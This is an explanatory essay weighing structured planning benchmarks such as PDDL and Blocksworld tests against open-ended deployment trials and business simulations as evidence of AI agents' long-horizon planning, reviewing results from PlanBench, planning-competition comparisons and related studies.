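# Structured planning tests and open-ended deployment as evidence of long-horizon planning in AI

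## The argument and its terms

Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal, and revising them when circumstances change. Researchers have two main ways to study how well AI systems plan over long stretches of work. They can give a system fully specified problems and grade its answers with a program, or they can give it long, loosely defined real work and study what it does. According to an argument now common in discussions of AI testing, the graded problems yield precise but narrow evidence, and real planning ability may show only in long, loosely defined work done with little human guidance.

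Parcel delivery can be set as a structured test or as an open-ended deployment. In the test, the planner receives a list of sixty parcels with deadlines, four vans and a table of driving times between addresses. It has to produce routes that meet every deadline in the fewest kilometres. The planner has all the relevant information, and a short program can grade the answer in a second. In the deployment, the planner runs a delivery service for a month. Some addresses are wrong, a driver falls ill, a bridge closes, and a large customer wants evening slots the service has never offered. The owner has never said whether a late parcel is worse than an expensive one. At the end of the month, two sensible people could go through the accounts and complaints and still disagree about whether it went well.

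The puzzle is a structured test, meaning a repeatable one whose designers fix the goal, the available actions and the grading in advance. A benchmark is a collection of such tests with a common score, and a checker is the program that decides whether a plan passes. The month of deliveries is an example of open-ended deployment, meaning use on real work whose goals, obstacles and standards of success nobody has fully set in advance.

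The planner in both cases is an agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. That software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Papers differ on whether the scaffold is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, uses "agent" for the model and its prompting. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, prompt, tools, memory and running software as a single system. The wider definition is safer for comparing tests, since *The Horizon Gap* reports that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish. For example, a delivery agent that performs well over a month may do so largely because its scaffold includes a good ledger.

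Deployment yields two sorts of evidence. The first comes from trials, such as handing an agent the delivery service for a month to learn what it can do, then reading its log. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation, a deliberate test on one or a few long real-world tasks that people judge mainly by reading what the agent did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, mainly to get the flaws fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count such work as an evaluation only if someone documents the agent's role systematically and in public. The second sort of evidence, records of everyday use, covers everything else, including logs, sales figures and surveys. These records cover far more work than any trial, but under much less controlled conditions,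 because users decide which jobs to give an agent and when to step in.

### What "long horizon" can mean

People call a task long for several different reasons. Peng and colleagues separate five quantities that go by the name of "long horizon":

- the smallest number of effective actions that completes the task
- the number of milestones that someone can verify separately
- the dependency depth, which is the number of stages on the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before
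- the running time of the agent's attempt
- the amount of earlier history that the model can see as it works

The number of milestones in a task and its dependency depth tend to rise together in ordinary work, but not always. Peng and colleagues give an example from programming. A hundred independent renames in a body of code make a hundred milestones with a dependency depth of one, because they can be done in any order and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Moving an application to a new data format may take only four stages: the schema that defines the data, the code that stores it, the interface that other programs call, and the client software. Each stage depends on the one before, so the depth is four, and a poor choice at the start can spoil everything after it. The migration demands far more planning, even though the renaming has twenty-five times as many milestones.

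Running time is an even worse guide to a task's length. An agent can retry a failed step all afternoon without making its task any longer, and a single command can change hundreds of files. In one trial by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent built and submitted a phone app in 45 minutes, then spent ten days checking whether Apple had approved it. How much history the model can see depends as much on the system as on the task. Chen and colleagues point out that a scaffold that keeps summarizing past steps can let a model that sees only a little text at once work through a long task.

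Time horizon is another widely quoted measure, separate from the five. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR made it famous. It helps employers judge the scale of work a model can handle, but a day of renaming and a day of migration count as equally long. Peng and colleagues point out that two tasks with the same human duration can differ in their number of stages, their dependency depth, the quality of their checkers and the difficulty of each step for the agent. A claim that an agent "plans over long horizons" is therefore unclear unless we know which quantity was long.

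### Two purposes of testing

Suppose the delivery agent's month ends in a loss. The owner mainly wants to know whether to keep using it, and so needs a deployment test, which establishes whether the whole system succeeds under realistic budgets and rules. A researcher may want to know why it failed, and so needs a diagnostic test. This is a controlled comparison that starts from states the tester can replay and changes one thing at a time. The distinction comes from Peng and colleagues, who hold that neither test replaces the other. They object that people keep drawing diagnoses from deployment results alone.

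The loss could have come from bad planning, but it could equally have come from small, unrelated slips that inevitably accumulate over a month of decisions, or from a few decisions harder than any in the puzzle. To distinguish these causes, Peng and colleagues propose the horizon residual, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate predicted from separately tested stages to the success rate on the whole task.

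The two purposes, diagnosis and deployment, correspond only loosely to the two kinds of evidence, structured tests and real work. Many structured tests run a complete system from start to finish and report only whether it passed, without showing why. And a reader of the log from a real-work trial can find the point where the agent lost track of its goal, which is at least the beginning of a diagnosis. But the distinction between the purposes does limit what a profitable month can show. The profit is strong evidence that the system can run this delivery service, but weaker evidence that it plans well, because a generous customer or a well-made scaffold could also account for the money.

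### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Structured tests isolate planning by fixing the goal, the information, the available actions and the grading.
2. Long real-world work leaves these things partly open.
3. Coping with what the work leaves open is part of planning.
4. Success with these things fixed does not reliably predict success with them open.
5. Deployment with little human help leaves them open.

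The argument has two possible conclusions. The moderate one is that structured tests provide limited evidence of an agent's ability to plan over long horizons. The strong one is that only open-ended deployment can show that ability.

Researchers in the field have long fixed conditions in the way premise 1 describes. Pollack and Horty (1999) recalled in *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* that, for many years, researchers on automated planning assumed a planner that knew everything relevant, actions that took effect at once and with certain results, goals that never changed, and a static world. These assumptions are attractive because they prevent anyone from blaming a failed plan on a missing fact or a broken van.

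Hardly anyone disputes that real work differs from structured tests. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) make a similar point about agents in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. They say that many evaluations assume a "clean interface" with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit objective, while agents in practice meet unclear rules, unreliable signals and several people who want different things.

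The difference may not be sharp. Herbert Simon argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems is vague and fluid, and he saw no reason to suppose that AI would need unknown concepts or techniques to handle the latter. A delivery firm with steady customers and good maps may face something close to the puzzle on most mornings. If Simon was right, fixed and open problems differ only in degree, and skill at one should carry over to the other to some extent. That would not refute premise 2, but it would give some reason to doubt premise 4.

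Premise 3 depends partly on how "planning" is defined. Chen and colleagues define it as turning a task into steps, and they classify recovery from failed steps separately, as execution control. On that narrow definition, planning ends once there is a good route list, and responding to the bridge closure tests something else. The premise is then false, and the puzzle measures planning quite well. On a broader definition that includes revising a plan when circumstances change, responding to the closure is part of planning.

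The broad definition has support in earlier research. Pollack and Horty argued that once the old assumptions are dropped, a planner needs more than better ways of forming plans. It must also manage its plans by deciding which commitments to keep, watching its surroundings for changes that matter, weighing new options against the current plan, filling in details as they become known, and coordinating with others. In *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning*, desJardins, Durfee and colleagues (1999) likewise held that a system in a complex real domain has to interleave planning with acting, and may have to plan again when the situation changes or an action fails.

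Even the broad definition of planning may not cover everything that real work leaves unspecified. The owner of the delivery service never said how to trade lateness against cost. Noticing that gap and asking about it is part of the job, but it is less clear whether this is planning or is better described as communication or judgment. An agent could be good at planning and bad at noticing such gaps, or the reverse. The premise is most convincing for changes and failures along the way, and weaker for goals that nobody stated.

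Premise 4 is the argument's main empirical claim. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect some scores to be too high and others too low. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a model can get very good at such tasks without gaining the wider skill. But an agent can also fail a benchmark because of a blocked web page or a clumsy interface that has little to do with the ability being tested. People who cite premise 4 against structured tests usually consider only the errors that raise scores.

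*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on a small version of the move from fixed tests to open-ended use. It gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on some cases, while the graders kept others hidden that an engineer would expect from the task description. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the models overestimated their own results on those cases by an average of 21 points. An agent's success under conditions it can inspect therefore overstates its success under hidden ones. But the hidden cases also had fixed goals and automatic grading, so the drop is far from a measure of how performance changes between tests and real use.

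The same results suggest that premise 4 should be split in two, because a test may fail to predict how well an agent will do and still predict which of several agents will do better. In Cole and colleagues' comparison of eleven models, the drop was between 10 and 22 points for ten of them. Only Gemini 4 Argon, which dropped 35 points, would have ranked much higher on the cases the agents could see, fifth instead of eighth. The order may be enough for a buyer choosing between agents, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a business for a month also needs to know how well it will do.

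Premise 5 depends mostly on the words "with little human help". Human intervention is any help, correction or decision that a person supplies while the agent is working. If the owner calls every morning to say which parcels matter most, the goal is no longer open, and a good month is evidence about the owner and agent together. Yet Kapoor and colleagues deliberately allow intervention in their trials. They are partly interested in elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, and a person who gets the agent past a login screen removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study. The two positions are compatible as long as people only remove obstacles of that kind and don't make the decisions the agent was supposed to make.

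### Who holds which conclusion

The moderate conclusion has wide support. Lee expects the capabilities we can measure to diverge increasingly from those we care about, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think clean evaluations often overestimate how ready agents are. The strongest advocates of open-ended trials claim about as much. Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluation as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement, and in the essay version of their paper they expressly decline to call it categorically more informative.

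The strong conclusion is harder to find stated explicitly. The closest version is in the introduction to Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast episode with the founders of Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. The introduction claims that nobody knows what a model can do in the real world without giving it inventory, a wallet, customers, competitors and some time. That claim concerns real-world capability in general, of which planning is one part. Andon Labs takes a related position on safety in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which describes real-world data as a requirement for building safe systems. But the company also maintains Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and its founders treat that as a serious test in its own right.

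The argument also has a logical gap. Premises 1 to 4 are enough for the moderate conclusion. The strong conclusion requires deployment to be the only open-ended setting, but premise 5 is just the claim that it is one such setting. A defender has to add that no repeatable test could be open-ended, and explain how success in deployment is evidence of planning in particular, since other things can also make a business do well.

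AI researchers had a similar dispute in the early 1990s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the field should be built on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could also study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where systematic experiments cost far less. Part of his reply applies here, because a real setting can be a software environment that experimenters control.

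Benchmark designers are now trying to make their tests gradually more open-ended. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that long tasks that end as soon as the agent meets its goal do not show whether it can track dependencies across hundreds of sub-tasks, recover from unexpected failures or use its own history. Its alternative is still a benchmark, but the agent operates a business with no set end point.

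*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose goal is only partly stated. They must build a customer-service system from a company's scattered records and from a simulated client who holds requirements that the records omit. The best configuration tested passed 23.9% of the final simulations, against 82.2% for a reference solution by experts, and the agents asked the client almost nothing. So a repeatable test can expose at least some failures to cope with an incomplete brief. Shi and colleagues deliberately moved some facts out of the records, but the client could supply these, and they checked that every fact remained recoverable. Because they know which facts the client holds, they can also count the requirements that an agent drew out and those it never asked about. They could not do this for an owner who has never decided how much lateness matters, because the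 owner would have no answer for the agent to draw out.

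## Fully specified planning problems and what solving them shows

Classical planning problems are a good way to check premise 1, the claim that structured tests isolate planning, because they fully specify the goal, the information, the available actions and the grading. Researchers have also used these problems for years to argue about whether language models can plan at all.

### How a formal planning problem works

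A classical planning problem consists of objects, an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of the facts currently true, such as "block C is on block A". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of putting a block down on a table. The only precondition is that the hand is holding the block. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. Every fact not listed in the action's effects stays the same.

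*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) puts this in set notation. If s is the set of true facts, an action a is possible when s contains all its preconditions, written pre(a) ⊆ s. Taking the action produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

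Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file describes the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the action of lifting one block off another looks like this, with ?x and ?y standing for any two blocks:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
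  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

Because the two files specify the problem completely, a program can check any proposed plan. The usual one is VAL. It starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and then updating the facts. At the end, it checks whether the facts satisfy the goal. If an action was impossible, VAL reports the first step that failed and the preconditions it violated (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*). VAL doesn't need a reference solution, so it accepts any plan that works.

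### A problem with three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B sit on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner has one hand, which can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top.

The goal has two parts, and the obvious approach is to finish one and then turn to the other. If the planner begins with "A on B", it takes C off A, puts C on the table, picks up A and stacks it on B. But now B has to go onto C, and A is in the way. The planner must take A off again, and needs ten actions in all. Beginning with "B on C" goes no better. Two actions achieve it, but A is now at the bottom of a tower, under both of the other blocks. The planner has to take the tower apart, and again needs ten actions. The shortest plan has six, and it moves back and forth between the two parts of the goal:

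1. Take C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who first described it. It exposed a weakness in early 1970s planning programs, many of which worked on one subgoal at a time. The problem is tiny, but solving it requires real planning, because the planner has to choose each step with the rest of the goal in mind.

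VAL accepts the six-action plan and both ten-action plans. It rejects a plan that starts by picking up A, because C is still on top of A. It also rejects a plan that stops once A is on B, because the final state lacks one of the goal facts, even though every action is possible.

Some tests accept any valid plan (satisficing planning), and others require a shortest one (optimal planning). In an easy problem from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Four actions were enough, but the model used six because it unnecessarily took the red block off a blue one first. This still counted as a success because the test accepted any valid plan.

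Researchers call this family of block-stacking problems Blocksworld. It also has a recipe that always gives a valid plan. The planner puts every block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. It moves no block more than twice and never has to consider how one part of the goal interferes with another. On the three-block problem, the recipe happens to produce the six-action plan. A valid plan is therefore weak evidence of how the planner found it, because the planner may have reasoned carefully about the order of steps or followed a routine that makes such reasoning unnecessary.

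### Why testers disguise the names

Blocksworld has been a standard example for decades, so language models' training data probably includes many solved problems. The names also give clues, since the word "stack" suggests what the action does even without the rules. Testers therefore often replace the names of objects, facts and actions with unrelated words or random strings. The problem stays the same, so a classical planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels, does exactly as well as before.

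Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) isolated the effect of renaming in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* by replacing a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld. One language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model never refused a problem, but it produced more malformed and impossible actions. Every problem kept the same shortest plans, so the fall reflects the model's reliance on familiar words rather than harder planning.

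It is less clear which version is the better test. Disguised names make it harder for a model to recall a known solution, but they also make the problem harder to read in a way that rarely occurs in real work, where things have their usual names. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues randomized the names of objects but kept the names of actions, arguing that disguising these would test symbol handling instead of the planning ability that people claim for language models. It is safest to report results for both versions, since the gap between them is informative.

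### The claim that language models cannot plan

PlanBench, released in 2022, was the main evidence in the early debate. It has eight kinds of test, including finding a valid plan, finding an optimal plan, checking a plan and replanning after a reported change. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reviewed two years of results on its simplest part, 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. When the names in the problems were disguised, no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back.

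Many researchers took such results to mean that language models retrieve something close to a remembered answer rather than reason their way to a plan. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of PlanBench's creators, argued that the models could help by proposing candidate plans, but that a separate verifier had to check that they were correct.

The debate changed with o1, an OpenAI model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The preview version solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems. It solved 52.8% when unrelated words replaced the names, and 37.3% when random strings did. These scores are hard to explain by retrieval alone. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed plans of at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 problems so that no plan could solve them. The model recognized 27 of these as impossible but wrote complete plans for 54.

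Another objection was that o1-preview was slow and expensive. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took about 40 seconds for each problem with ordinary names, and 100 problems cost around $42. A later version of the work, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), argued that accuracy alone was misleading because other ways of spending the same money on computing could do just as well. That is a good argument about which system to buy, but it has little bearing on whether the model can plan.

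### Frontier models against classical planners

The best evidence on newer models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. Many were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted.

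For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Among the language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, GPT-5 solved 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and DeepSeek R1 solved 157. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

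The table compares the best planner with the best model, in numbers of tasks solved out of 45.

| Domain | What the planner has to do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
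| Miconic | carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | gather samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead depends heavily on the choice of domains. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but in the other six domains it solved 156 to Scorpion Maidu's 181. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would have given 253 solved tasks. The result shows that a general language model can now compete with specialized planners, but not that it is the better planner overall.

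Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. They are weaker in Rovers and Sokoban. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 Rovers tasks, while LAMA solved 34. In Sokoban a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, and a routine that works on one map may fail on another.

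With random strings in place of the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, close to Scorpion Maidu's 234. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. However, Gemini's reasoning showed that it still consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone, though it never identified the other four domains.

Recognizing the domains may have helped Gemini, but it can't account for the whole result. When the names changed, the number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it never recognized and from 104 to 97 in the four it did. The net loss was seven tasks in each group, so its performance held up about as well in the domains it didn't recognize.

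Language models still need far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed far more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Similar scores with meaningful and random names can therefore hide a large difference in the amount of reasoning needed.

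### Two tests with much worse results

Other recent tests seem to contradict this. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to walk to the box and push it to the goal. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations. Performance declined steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the models failed almost completely on the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues suggest this points to a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

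ACPBench Hard, a benchmark by Kokel and colleagues, tests the skills involved in planning separately. Its 1,040 questions cover 13 domains and eight skills, such as listing every action that is currently possible, predicting what an action will change, or naming a fact that must become true on the way to the goal. They tested ten ordinary language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, and five reasoning models: o1-mini, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and the 20B and 120B versions of GPT OSS. The best model overall, o1-preview, correctly predicted what an action would change in 89% of cases and chose a good next action in 80%, but it correctly listed all the possible actions in only 44%. No model scored above 13% at identifying an action that could never become possible.

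Weaker models are part of the explanation, since neither of these tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro or the full GPT-5. But DeepSeek R1 was included in all three tests, and in Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's it solved 157 tasks, including 10 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, which are real mazes. The provider may have served different versions of the model, but that could hardly explain why it would solve mazes and then fail in a corridor.

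Counting is a more likely explanation. The map of a corridor is a row of identical characters, and the correct answer is one letter repeated the right number of times. Scoring required an exact match, so a single extra step made the whole answer wrong. In PDDL, by contrast, every square has its own name, and each step of a plan includes the squares the player leaves and enters, which gives the model a running record of its position. Monti and colleagues also think counting is the main cause. They calculate that a model with a small chance p of losing count at each square gets through a corridor of length ℓ with probability of about (1 − p)^ℓ. If p is 3%, the model would be right 47% of the time at 25 squares and 5% at 100.

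A second experiment supports this reading. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves, but results improved only slightly. The planner could not make an illegal move or lose track of the current position, so the remaining errors lay mostly in the description, where the model often got the corridor's length wrong. SokoBench is useful evidence that a model can misread a simple scene, which matters for uses such as directing a warehouse robot. It is weak evidence about planning, because a corridor involves no choices and no steps to put in order. Monti and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check.

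ACPBench Hard is harder to dismiss because its questions are about planning, but two features of the test make the scores look worse. When a question asked for all the possible actions, a model got no credit for an answer that missed one. With partial credit, o1-preview's score on these questions would have risen from 44% to 57%. The test also limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which is very little room for a reasoning model. DeepSeek R1 listed the possible actions correctly in just 5% of cases, while DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model from the same company, did so in 21%. A reasoning model should not do worse than an ordinary one unless something is cutting its reasoning short. However, Kokel and colleagues saw no benefit from the higher limit they gave GPT OSS.

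A model can also produce a good plan without having all of these skills. It only needs to find one possible action that leads towards the goal, not list every possible action. A classical planner needs the full list because it searches systematically and may otherwise miss the only solution. Kokel and colleagues designed the questions partly to test whether language models could serve as parts of such a planner. A low score is a bigger problem for that use than for writing plans directly.

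### How plans can run to hundreds of steps

Corrêa and colleagues found that models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5 for the lift problem Miconic. This should be impossible if the models lose track of a plan after 25 moves.

A study from Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, helps explain it. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems and counted its reasoning tokens. On the problems it solved, the model used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. This suggests that it followed a fixed procedure, one block after another, without exploring many alternatives. At that rate, a 1,000-step plan would take about 47,000 tokens, which is within the limit Gemini 3.1 Pro had in the competition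 domains.

The procedure works well because the problems divide easily into separate parts. In most of Bohnet and colleagues' problems, each goal block (a block named in the goal) started in a different tower. The model could dig out each one separately, and its plan was long only because there were many to dig out. It found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Bohnet and colleagues then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that reaching one affected the other. The model still found valid plans for about 58% of problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Interference between goals, which also makes the three-block problem difficult, led the model to use a more wasteful routine.

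Corrêa and colleagues saw something similar in their Blocksworld tasks, where Gemini often unstacked everything and started again. Their scoring didn't penalize this because any valid plan counted. They add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that long plans in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, repeat one simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan may require careful thought about conflicting subgoals. A 200-step plan is strong evidence that a model can keep track of a changing situation over many steps, but much weaker evidence that it can look 200 steps ahead.

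There is also some evidence that these are separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the ACPBench Hard questions to newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and analysed which questions each model got right. Two underlying abilities explained the pattern much better than one. One is working out which actions are possible and what they change, and the other is recognising what can or can't ever be reached from the current state and what any route to the goal must pass through. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a separate chance for each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other.

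Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. This would fit Gemini's trouble in Sokoban, where a player has to see which pushes make the goal unreachable. But the connection is a guess, because the largest models Huang and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What a valid plan establishes

When VAL accepts a plan, we know that its actions follow the task's rules and lead from the initial state to the goal. This result doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. If the plan is long, we also know that the model avoided fatal errors over many steps, because a single impossible action would have made the plan fail. When a model solves many newly generated tasks without tools, we know that it can do this repeatedly and isn't reciting stored answers to those tasks. In 2023, many researchers doubted that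 language models would ever be able to do this.

Premise 1 is therefore right that the format rules out outside causes of failure. But a single score on a fixed set of problems reflects both planning and the model's other abilities, such as reading unfamiliar names, counting squares or fitting its reasoning into a token limit. Testers can only separate these by changing one condition at a time, as Debnath and colleagues did with the names.

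A score that counts valid plans also doesn't measure whether a model can recognize an impossible goal. This matters in practice because a delivery planner that can't recognize unachievable deadlines will send out vans that can't meet them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks among their fifty. Across all models and prompting methods, only 32 of 360 attempts identified the task as impossible. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. These are older models without built-in reasoning, so current ones may do better.

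The same study shows that a model's success at writing plans may reveal little about its ability to carry one out. In one version of the test, the models wrote a complete plan. In another, they acted as agents in the same simulated world, taking one step at a time and checking the current state whenever they liked. The best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 77.5% for written plans to 40% for agents, even though an agent could have written a full plan first and then followed it. The agents checked the state before only about 7% of their actions, and most of their failures came from trying something impossible. The test ended an agent's attempt after one impossible action, which is harsh, but a written plan also fails if it contains one. Nothing in the simulated world was hidden or uncertain, so open-endedness did not cause the drop.

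The usual format leaves other abilities untested because it keeps the old assumptions that Pollack and Horty described. The planner never has to find a missing fact, as it would in tests with hidden information, or doubt a fact it has been given. No other person or program interferes with its plan. PlanBench includes replanning, but the tester announces what has changed, so the model never has to notice that its plan needs repair. Even the delivery puzzle with sixty parcels goes beyond what Corrêa and colleagues tested, since it has deadlines and requires the fewest kilometres. PDDL has extensions for times and quantities, but their tasks did not use them.

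Somebody also has to write the PDDL files. For the month of deliveries, they would have to decide in advance which facts matter, what every action requires and what counts as success, and much of the job's difficulty lies in those decisions. A PDDL test spares language models this work, but it also does not measure their ability to handle ordinary language and incomplete instructions, which Corrêa and colleagues count among their strengths. A language model could at least start on the delivery service from the owner's emails, whereas Scorpion Maidu could not start until someone had written the files.

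## Simulated worlds with hidden information and delayed results

To include what formal puzzles leave out, a tester can write a program that simulates a business, with customers who come and go and bills that fall due, and let an agent run it for a simulated year. Several research groups have built such programs. Their results bear on premise 2 because they show how much of the open-endedness of real work a repeatable test can include, and on premise 3 because they show whether coping with that open-endedness looks like planning.

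### What a business hides, delays and changes

A world is partially observable when the agent can't see everything that affects how its actions will turn out. A café owner can see that sales fell on Tuesday, but not whether customers disliked the new coffee or roadworks kept them away. Researchers often model such a world as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state s, and the agent receives only an observation o that depends on s. The agent then chooses an action, which changes the state and may earn a reward. The same observation can fit several states, so a good plan needs actions that gather information and later steps that depend on the results, rather than a fixed list like the six steps with the blocks.

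Feedback is delayed when the result of a decision arrives long after the decision, so an agent's ranking can depend on when the test ends. Suppose one agent spends $50,000 at the start on a new product that brings in $10,000 a month from month three, while a second agent leaves its money in the bank and earns nothing. The first agent is down $30,000 after month four and up $10,000 after month eight. It therefore ranks second if the test ends after month four and first if it ends after month eight, even though both agents made the same decisions in either case.

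In a changing environment, the facts behind a plan shift while the agent carries it out. For example, a competitor might copy the new product and end the investor's income after month six. The investor would then have received $40,000 and be $10,000 down. The launch may still have been the right decision given what anyone could have known at the start, so a single final balance is poor evidence about the quality of a plan, though a simulation can repeat the year with different chance events.

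Some tests beyond the formal puzzles lack one or more of these features. In DeepPlanning, a 2026 benchmark, agents produce multi-day travel plans and multi-product shopping lists. The agent must use tools to look up what it needs, meet detailed requirements for each item and keep the whole plan within limits on time or money. The task involves a mild kind of hidden information and tests whether an agent can work out how one booking restricts the rest. But the test ends with the finished plan, so the agent never has to repair a plan it has begun to carry out, as it would if a hotel lost a reservation halfway through the trip.

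### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a much fuller simulation, in which an agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million. The score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python code that calls 34 tools and searches a database of 19 tables. It uses these to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, rent server capacity, pay for customer support and negotiate with large clients. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week.

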